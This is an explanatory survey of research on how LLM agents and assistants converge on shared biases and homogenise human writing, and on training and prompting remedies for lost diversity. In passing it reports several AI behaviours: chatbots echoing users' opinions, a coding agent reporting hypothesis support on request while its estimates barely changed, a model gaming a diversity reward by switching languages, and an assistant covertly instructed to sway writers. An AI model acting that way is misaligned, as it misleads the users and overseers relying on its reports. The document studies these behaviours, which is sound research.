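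Agents on Llama 3.1 70B that could choose only the letters Q or M started out neutral, choosing M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first rounds, which is within the range of chance. After one round, an agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't, and M's share was still close to half. By the third choice, M's share had risen to 56.3 per cent. Agents with more experience chose M more often, their partners switched to match them, and the group tended to settle on M.

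The imbalance came from how the agents reacted to two failures in a row. If an agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. After the reverse history, in which the agent had played Q first and then M, a neutral agent would choose Q just as often, but these agents chose it only 45.1 per cent of the time.

So the agents were unbiased only in their first choice. The model already had a preference, because it responded unevenly to certain histories. Researchers would find this preference in a single agent if they gave it both versions of a history and compared the results. The group supplies such histories and allows a small preference to grow.

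Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) in effect carried out that test in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded a model's response to every possible memory, then simulated large groups from the recorded probabilities. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are only 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents, so in this game a group's behaviour can be predicted from tests of one agent, provided the tests include its memories. An agent in open conversation has too many possible histories to test this way.

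The researchers used word pairs that are more sensitive than letters. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same preferences individually, but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his". Alone, Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The outcome became more predictable as groups grew, and the group size needed to make it certain was two agents in one case and about 10,000 in another.

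### What Moltbook can show

Experiments like these use short prompts and artificial tasks. Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory, and the agents there were clearly not independent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and almost 129,000 posts and comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of these messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent. The most common template, which began "we are drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times, and another advertised a cryptocurrency.

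A shared model alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. Agents that share a model tend to repeat ideas in different words, but the duplicates on Moltbook were verbatim, and the remaining messages had few words in common. The agents may have copied each other, or one person may have posted the same text from many accounts, which seems more likely for the advertisements.

The agents had little opportunity to persuade one another, at least in public. Holtz found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for 40 days and found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Estimates of the mutual share range from about 1 to 20 per cent, because researchers collected different comments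 over different periods, but all are below the human range. An agent could still adopt an opinion from a post without replying, and the threads would not show this influence.

The agents also act alike because they share instructions. The standard set-up instructs an agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. When the site's operators redesigned this file in March, daily posts fell by half. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Thousands of agents on different models could therefore change their behaviour at the same time without learning the new behaviour from training data or from one another.

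Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, conclude that public records aren't enough to determine how much of Moltbook's content came from human prompting, and note that the site did little to verify who ran an account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to infer human prompting from the timing of posts, since an agent on a schedule posts more regularly than a person. By this measure, the material that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness, a new religion and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

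According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the text files that set an agent's character can also specify its beliefs and posting rules, and some owners specify more than others. An agent that posts on its own schedule may still be repeating its owner's opinions. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that a large population of agents can lack independence, but it does not reliably show how agents influence one another.

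### Agreement with the user

Open disagreement was almost absent from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified the relations between comments and the posts they answered, and found conflict in only 0.01 per cent of them. An assistant that rarely contradicts its user has a similar fault, because its answer depends on the user's opinion as well as the question.

Agents' dependence on their users can make them look more varied. Suppose two people ask the same model about a tax, one for it and one against, and each assistant sides with its own user. The two answers differ, so they would appear varied on a measure of similarity, but neither user has gained a second opinion. If the correlation between a user's errors and an assistant's were 0.8, together they would count as about 1.1 independent judges (2 ÷ 1.8).

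In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent five chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. These models are far behind current assistants, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

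A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that a chatbot echoes its users. Of the 333 opinions, 199 favoured the topic and 134 opposed it. A chatbot that always took the favourable side, whatever its user thought, would have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, which is close to the lowest of the five ratios. It is also correct to agree that climate change is a real concern. A better test would be to ask a chatbot the same question three times, as a user who supports the claim, one who opposes it and one who gives no opinion. If the chatbot agreed with both the supporter and the opponent, its answer to the neutral user would show which of them it had echoed.

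## Effects on users and on later training data

An assistant that sides with its user adopts the user's opinion, but assistants also influence their users. Someone who accepts an assistant's plot for a story passes on habits the assistant learned in training. If the story goes online, a developer may collect it as training text, so an agent's bias can spread both through its users and through the training data of later models.

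### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people were asked to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

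Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the embedding similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised it by 0.87 points and access to five by 0.72, or about 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the assistant but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

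The unaided writers are a good baseline because writers were randomly assigned to get help or not. But the experiment can't show how much of the effect is specific to language models, because it had no group of writers who all took ideas from the same novelist. Such a group would probably have written similar stories too.

### Later studies of writing and ideas

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenising effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If the scores are normally distributed, a random score from the AI group will show more similarity than one from the unaided group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

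The effect was stronger when the task set a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than when it was open-ended, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect also seemed to persist in new tasks after people stopped using the AI, though few studies tested this.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared 372,793 college applicants' personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, and raters thought them more creative.

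The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions could also have affected what minority applicants wrote about, and the trends were strongest among them. Moon and colleagues therefore ran three controlled experiments, in which AI use produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. The newspaper To Vima reports that essays students revised with AI stayed more distinctive than essays the AI wrote from scratch.

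Writing style is converging too. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much writing complexity varied from text to text in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it was already falling, but it then fell nearly three times as fast. On Reddit, the amount of AI-written text predicted later falls in variance, but that test estimated about 40 coefficients from roughly 60 months of data, so it is weak evidence.

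The experiment by Sourati and colleagues is stronger evidence. They had three models polish stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent across datasets and models (11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation), while the meaning stayed almost the same, as measured by embedding similarity. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old, and a newer one might follow the author's style more closely.

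Skewed opinions can spread in the same way as style. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant changed what people wrote and still affected their views weeks later. In another study, AI autocomplete made Indian participants' wording more like Americans' and described Indian traditions such as Diwali in generic terms.

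### Chatbots compared with web search

People also use assistants to look things up. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the range of claims in chatbot answers with the range in Google results. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using the same 200 prompt templates for each topic, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, using the same entropy formula used earlier for the effective number of answers.

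A model that produces many rare claims needs a larger sample before they all appear. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each source's full range they had captured, and cut the larger samples down to match the least complete one. Their statistical model gives these averages:

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 940 |
| Language model given search results | 1,596 |
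| Up to 40 top Google pages | 3,111 |

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so the search results were 18.7 per cent more varied than its answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes the answers as "18.7 per cent less varied", but they were about 16 per cent less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured less of the full range than the samples of answers did.

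Newer models produced more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Small models produced more varied claims than large ones, perhaps because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

The comparison concerns what many people would read collectively. One person may well find more claims in a single chatbot answer than on the first web page they open, and few people read 40 pages. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the extra variety on the web may be mistakes.

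They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for topics from five of eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The prompts were in English, so a user who asked in the local language might get different claims.

Advice can be equally insensitive to where a person lives. *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026) reports a study by Derek Holliday, who asked four models more than 30,000 times whether a data centre would be good for a particular resident. The resident's location explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in the advice. The concerns that residents mentioned, such as their electricity bill, mattered far more.

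### Research carried out with AI

The article by 刘 also describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific papers, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release, but that their papers became more similar in content and style. The timing suggests a link with AI but doesn't establish one.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such narrowing in the choice of methods. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams' methods, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

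The agents still varied little in some of their choices. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. When combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents seem to have chosen a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

Instructions changed the agents' conclusions more than their calculations. When told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates barely changed. Researchers who share an expectation could therefore get the same conclusion from agents whose methods differ.

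### How a rare answer disappears

The second route begins when a model's output enters a later model's training data. Suppose that 1 per cent of people say "hornbeam" when asked to name a tree. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 answers, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the 100 answers is "hornbeam" is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model can't learn the answer or pass it on. If two of the answers are "hornbeam", the next model gives that answer 2 per cent of the time, and the process repeats.

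| Rounds of training | Chance that the hornbeam has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The hornbeam's average share stays at 1 per cent, because lucky rounds balance unlucky ones. But an unusually high share can fall again, whereas a share of zero is permanent. If an answer has share p and the next corpus contains n answers, its new share p′ has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. It follows that

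average of p′(1 − p′) = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

The variety of yes-or-no answers, measured by their variance p(1 − p), shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n each round, where n is the number of answers. The loss is 1 per cent with 100 answers and negligible with a million.

Real training corpora are so large that chance alone would remove only very rare answers. A preference for common answers removes rare ones much faster. If 1 per cent of people name a hornbeam, everybody else names an oak, and the model writes at a temperature of 0.5, the hornbeam's share falls to about 0.01 per cent in one round, however large the corpus. Current models already name the oak far more often than people do.

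Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the gradual damage from such training. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

### Keeping the human data

A developer can keep the old corpus and add new answers to it. If the original 100 answers include one hornbeam and each later round adds 100 more, the hornbeam is still one of 1,100 answers after ten rounds, even if no model ever mentions it. A later model can still learn it, although it is now rarer in the data.

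In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger corpus explained only part of this difference. Performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the stories each round with a larger set of purely synthetic ones.

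They also analysed a simpler case, a sequence of linear models. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, round i adds at most about 1/i² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With a growing but purely synthetic corpus, round i adds about 1/i, and that sum has no limit. In units of the first model's error, the totals are roughly:

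| Rounds | Replace the data | Growing, purely synthetic corpus | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

This is good evidence against the prediction that models will inevitably become useless, but weaker evidence that rare answers will survive, because average error barely rises when a model underestimates them. If a model gives the hornbeam a probability of 0.1 per cent when the true share is 1 per cent, its average loss rises by only 0.014. In a test with pictures of faces, keeping all the data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The "real" children's stories were themselves synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

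Later work supports the main result but shows further drawbacks. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data still ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small early model, for seven further rounds with different shares of synthetic text, adding fresh human text each time. The damage almost levelled off when only part of the text was synthetic, but kept growing when all of it was synthetic.

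*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. This doesn't contradict the other results, because such a model doesn't necessarily get worse from one round to the next.

All these remedies need human text free of the models' habits, and the first route makes such text harder to find. If people write more like their assistants, a corpus that excludes every machine-written page can still contain the assistants' style and ideas. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a similar loop on shopping and streaming platforms, where users follow an agent's recommendations and the platform then trains the agent on what they chose. In its mathematical model, recommendations become concentrated over time and niche products can be the first to disappear.

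Assistants that search the web could feed AI-written text into their own answers without any retraining. Graphite, a commercial firm, simulated AI systems that cite AI-written web pages and reports that 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. That percentage depends on the simulations' assumptions and is not an estimate of how likely the real web is to collapse. Graphite also estimates that there are now as many AI-written articles online as human-written ones.

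### Forecasts of a narrower culture

Some researchers expect much broader effects. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, identifies conditions under which cheap access to AI could harm public understanding, because models tend to produce middle-of-the-range views. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes an opinion paper that warns of a loss of collective wisdom and the ability to adapt. The experiments on stories and essays make these forecasts more plausible, but they measured particular tasks over short periods, so they don't show that a whole society now has fewer ideas.

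A group's output can become less varied even as each person in it encounters more ideas. Suppose that 100 people each have three ideas of their own, all different, and an assistant suggests the same ten to everybody. Each person now has 13 ideas to choose from. If everyone writes about one idea and half of them choose one of the assistant's, the group produces at most 60 different ideas, compared with 100 without the assistant. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) draws the same distinction between the ideas available to one person and the diversity of the collective.

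The loss depends on how many people use the suggestions unchanged. If only ten of the 100 did so and each chose a different one, the group could still produce 100 different ideas. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) likewise argues that the outcome depends on whether people defer to AI output or question and recombine it. The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whom 刘 cites, is fairly optimistic, pointing out that new small-scale cultures kept emerging during globalisation even as the number of languages fell. Some writers already avoid words and phrases that sound like AI, which may restore some variety of style but won't necessarily make their ideas more varied.

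## Methods of correcting inherited bias

Keeping human text in the corpus slows the loss of rare answers, but it doesn't remove the prejudices and favourites an agent already has. Its developer can try to remove them by changing the training data or the reward. Most users and researchers can't retrain a model, so they have to change the sampling settings, change the prompt, or combine the model with data about real people.

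### Removing and adding training text

Deleting unwanted text works well for a chatbot that retrieves its replies from a store, because the chatbot can't use a deleted reply. Liu and colleagues call this fix "trivial but effective". It works less well for a network that composes its replies, because the network can build an insult out of harmless words, and a profanity filter leaves polite stereotypes in the corpus.

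For their composing network, Liu and colleagues added text instead. Their method, usually called counterfactual data augmentation, copies each exchange that contains a word from a list of group terms and replaces those words with their counterparts in the copy. If the original corpus has a friendly reply to "he has a really cute laugh", the new one also has a friendly reply to "she has a really cute laugh". The corpus grew from about 2.6 million exchanges to 4.2 million.

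They also tried a method for developers who can't change the data. The network represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and an extra term in the loss penalises the distance between the lists for paired words such as "he" and "she":

loss = usual loss + k × sum of the distances between paired words

Here k sets the strength of the penalty. These are some of the results:

| Replies to each version | Original network | Swapped copies added | Paired words pulled together |
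|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, male → female words | 36.8% → 40.1% | 35.8% → 37.3% | 23.0% → 23.0% |
| Strongly positive, male → female words | 2.62% → 2.53% | 1.89% → 1.70% | 1.82% → 1.82% |
| Family words per 1,000 replies, male → female words | 22 → 35 | 2.7 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies, standard → African American English | 81 → 134 | 51 → 50 | 4.6 → 4.7 |

The swapped copies closed most of the gaps, although the small gap in strongly positive replies grew. But the network also almost stopped producing replies about family, which partly explains why it treated the two versions equally.

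Moving the network's representations of paired words such as "he" and "she" closer together made the results for the two genders identical, probably because the network could no longer distinguish the words. It would then also fail to distinguish them where the difference matters, as in a question about medication. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may also make replies less varied. They measured variety in the original network's replies but didn't report it for the corrected networks.

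Both methods also depend on a list of word pairs, so they miss stereotypes that a name or an occupation conveys. More recent work, such as that of Demir and colleagues, compares whole requests.

### Rewarding answers that are good and different

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so ten copies of a good joke all earn the full reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward so that it also depends on the other answers to the same prompt. Their method, called DARLING, uses

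reward = quality × diversity

where diversity is the share of the other answers that a classifier judges to differ in meaning from this one.

In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug", and each of the other two differs from all the rest. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes each have a diversity of 1. If all four had a quality of 0.9, the bug jokes would each receive a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.9. The average is 0.75, and training makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The pun therefore becomes less likely, even though it is as good as the other jokes.

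Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama on 10,000 prompts, once with a reward for quality alone and once with DARLING. The table shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model, and how many answers with different meanings each model gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model | Training | Answers preferred | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
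| Llama, 8 billion weights | Original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Original | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model and added some variety to the larger one. When asked four times for a shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, its answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

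The method also helped with competition mathematics, where a model that tries different approaches is more likely to find one that works. With one attempt per problem, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 1.9 percentage points more problems than the same model trained for quality alone. With 128 attempts, it solved 10.2 points more.

The gains depend on how the program measures diversity. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the mathematics model often earned the reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. It was less accurate on a single attempt than the model trained for quality alone.

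Multiplying the quality and diversity scores has a weakness too, because it can rank a mediocre answer above an excellent one. For example, an answer with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 scores 0.5, while one with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5 scores only 0.45. A newer method prevents some of these cases by setting a minimum quality.

### One model in six roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents this method, called MoDA. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each of 10,000 prompts. A reward model scores them, and the program stores the lowest, average and highest score for each prompt. Training then repeats the following steps:

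1. The model answers a prompt six times, under instructions that run from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no other description, and all six use the same weights.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score, s.
3. The program compares s with a threshold for that prompt:

   threshold = lowest + α × (highest − average)

4. Each answer earns a quality reward proportional to tanh((s − threshold) ÷ σ). This is negative below the threshold and positive above it, and it levels off, so an extremely high score adds little. The number σ sets how quickly it levels off.
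5. An answer at or above the threshold also earns a diversity reward, (1 − cosine) ÷ 2, where the cosine is its embedding similarity to the nearest of the other five answers.
6. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and any mention of the role.
7. Training makes answers with above-average totals more likely and the rest less likely, with a further penalty for moving too far from the original model.

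If the original model's five answers scored 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores 3 earns no diversity reward, however unusual it is.

Measuring each answer's distance to the nearest other answer also matters. If five roles say "navy" and one says "teal", an average distance would give each "navy" some credit for differing from "teal", while the nearest distance gives it none.

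After training, users can run the same request under several roles to get several answers, or leave out the role to get just one. Leaving it out is useful for the many questions that have only one right answer, such as when Einstein was born.

The researchers tested MoDA mainly on Qwen3-8B. When they asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original model named 18 different shades and the trained one 40. They also compared it with DivPO, an older method that trains on pairs of answers, preferring rare good ones to common poor ones. With written reasoning turned off, the results were:

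| Measure | Original | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score on open-ended queries | 1.83 | 2.86 | 4.40 |
| Average on seven general tests | 62.9% | 66.2% | 73.2% |

About five sixths of MoDA's gain in general ability came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the original model did much better with reasoning turned on. With reasoning on, MoDA's average gain was only one point, and its score on school mathematics fell from 90.3 to 83.9 per cent. The training may mostly have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

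The extra variety can also be excessive. With reasoning on, the average embedding distance between answers to the same open-ended query rose from 0.14 to 0.91. If that distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the answers were about as dissimilar as answers to unrelated questions in earlier studies, although those studies used a different embedding model. The quality score on NoveltyBench also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39.

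One example suggests how quality can suffer. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, also does not often appear on such lists.

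Variations of MoDA show which parts of the method matter. Numbered roles without training produced much less variety than the full method. Training for quality alone reduced variety further, while training for diversity alone produced the most variety but severely reduced the accuracy of the answers given under the roles. When the quality and diversity rewards were simply added together, the result depended heavily on how each was weighted.

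*Forty Shades of Blue* also retested DARLING on Qwen3-8B and got worse results than Li and colleagues had. DARLING averaged 62.7 per cent on the seven general tests with Li and colleagues' training recipe and 57.9 per cent with MoDA's prompts, both below the original model's 62.9. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But the two papers also measured different things, and a model can write answers that judges prefer while getting more facts wrong.

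Neither method has a human baseline. Nobody has counted how many shades 100 people would name, so 40 may be too few or too many.

### Temperature and min-p sampling

Users can raise a finished model's temperature to make its output more varied, if the provider allows it, but this also produces more odd words. Min-p sampling tries to keep the good alternatives and remove the bad ones by discarding every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's.

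Suppose a model gives "oak" a probability of 95 per cent, "pine" 3 per cent and "maple" 2 per cent, and min-p removes every word with less than 0.1 times the probability of the most likely word. The cut-off is 9.5 per cent, so only "oak" remains and the answers become less varied than before. If the program first raises the temperature to 2, the probabilities become about 76, 13 and 11 per cent, and all three words pass the new cut-off of 7.6 per cent. The higher temperature produces the variety, and min-p can only make it safer by removing very unlikely words.

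Jiang and colleagues found that their models' answers stayed very similar under min-p sampling and concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't rule out other remedies that work without retraining. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. Schaeffer had earlier reanalysed human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p and found that their first evaluation left out a third of the scores. Neither that evaluation nor a second one showed that min-p improved quality or diversity over ordinary sampling.

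Jiang and colleagues had not tested any change to training, so they had no evidence that changing it would work better. DARLING and MoDA now provide some evidence, at least for small and medium-sized models.

### Why asking for variety only partly works

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining by rewording their request for a metaphor in five ways, with the same 15 models and 12 topics. In one version they asked for a creative metaphor, in another they told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and in a third they told it to work out what most language models would write and then choose something else.

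All five wordings increased the variety of the embeddings on most measures. The poet persona had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the models' pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 44 to 120. Longer answers can't explain this increase, because the poet persona gave the shortest answers.

The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0 for the poet, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of labelled answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the share of answers the model couldn't label roughly doubled, to between 39 and 45 per cent, so the count may have missed some new ideas.

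Parikh found what looks like the opposite when 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit. Most answers were either durian (44 per cent) or rambutan (34 per cent).

Both results can be true. Variety also increased in Parikh's test, where the models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked just for a fruit. But the answers were still concentrated on a few fruits. Even if the nine least common fruits were equally frequent, the effective number of fruits would be only about 4.7.

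Asking a model to name an "unusual" fruit changes its probabilities so that apple becomes unlikely and durian becomes the obvious answer. Models with similar training share this new answer. They also share a second choice, so telling each of them to avoid the most common answer can move them all to the same alternative.

The two tests also measure different things. One-word answers become more varied only if the model names a different fruit, but a metaphor that still compares time to a river can get a quite different embedding because it mentions glaciers or drowned clocks. A better prompt may therefore give a writer fresher phrasing, but adding the word "unusual" probably won't produce an answer that nobody else has.

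### Several answers with probabilities

In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. A program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for a list changes what a typical reply contains, since a typical list of five jokes has five different ones, while the most typical single joke is an overused one. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did.

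When a model states probabilities for its answers, it generates them as text rather than reading them from its internal probabilities, and they may not match how often people would give each answer. The model also responds to each request without access to its other responses, so if a thousand users separately ask for five names, "Elara" may appear on every list.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, added a memory to the method. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. In their version, the model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A tracker records how often each name has appeared in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run. The program chooses a set with probability

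P(set) ∝ stated probability × exp(−λ × overuse)

where overuse is the sum of the recorded shares of the names in the set and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take three sets with stated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and overuse of 0.2, 0.05 and 0. With λ = 10, their chances become 15, 40 and 44 per cent, so the model's favourite set is now the least likely. A stricter version picks the set with the highest stated probability among those in which every name has a recorded share below 2 per cent.

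The main measure was the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories would have the same name. The table splits this chance into the part due to names that were already common before the correction and the part due to names that became common afterwards. It also shows the share of names in the English stories that appear in US birth records.

| Method | Same name, old favourites | Same name, new favourites | Real names |
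|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second agent that checks for repeated names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Five sets of names, strict tracker | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

Banning overused character names removed those names, but the models began to overuse others. One model named 44 characters Hemlock, and the models used far more invented names than before. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

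Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets of names. Combined with placeholders, this cut the chance of a shared name by 89 per cent, and adding the strict tracker raised the reduction to 95 per cent. Placeholders alone can't explain the effect, because Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when the models filled the placeholders in the ordinary way.

The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. In a blind comparison, three readers had no significant preference between the corrected stories and the originals, but they compared only a few dozen pairs, and one of them was a study author. The tracker controls only names, so the stories may still repeat other details, such as making the character a lighthouse keeper.

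### Agents built from human data

These remedies make output more varied, but a simulated survey needs variety that matches that of real people. To achieve this, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and put each transcript into an agent's prompt. The agents matched about 69 per cent of their human counterparts' answers to a large social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The agents' accuracy was therefore 85 per cent of the people's own consistency, compared with about 71 per cent for agents given only demographic details.

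Comparing agents with people's own consistency is fair, because an agent can't be expected to predict answers that the person would change anyway. But matching individuals doesn't guarantee the right spread of answers. Later tests of digital twins were less encouraging. For example, Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups, and Verasight's understated differences between political parties. Not all of those twins were based on such long interviews, but a researcher who interviews every participant for two hours saves much less money by simulating them.

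Another approach is to tune the model on records of human behaviour. This worked for Skobelev and colleagues, who trained theirs on answers to the surveys they wanted to reproduce. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) tried to use tuning to create agents with recognisably different personalities. They tuned two small models on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue labelled with Myers-Briggs personality types, then had them hold conversations in assigned types. Three language models tried to identify each speaker's type. The tuned models were no better at playing their types than the original ones, although tuning made one model's wording more varied.

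The judges often disagreed with one another, so the experiment may have missed a real improvement. The training data also matched the task poorly, because most of the text was forum posts, while the test used conversations about leading a meeting, distributing medical supplies and wearing masks. The labels for the dialogue were a classifier's predictions, and psychologists dispute whether the Myers-Briggs types are valid. Human data seem to help most when they record the behaviour the agents have to reproduce.

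### A separate component for beliefs

Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, leave the language model unchanged and learn the differences between people separately. The language model answers a question several times, and the program combines these answers into one reference answer. A small second network takes the question and a person's profile and produces a "belief bias", which shifts the reference answer for that person:

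person's answer = reference answer + belief bias + noise

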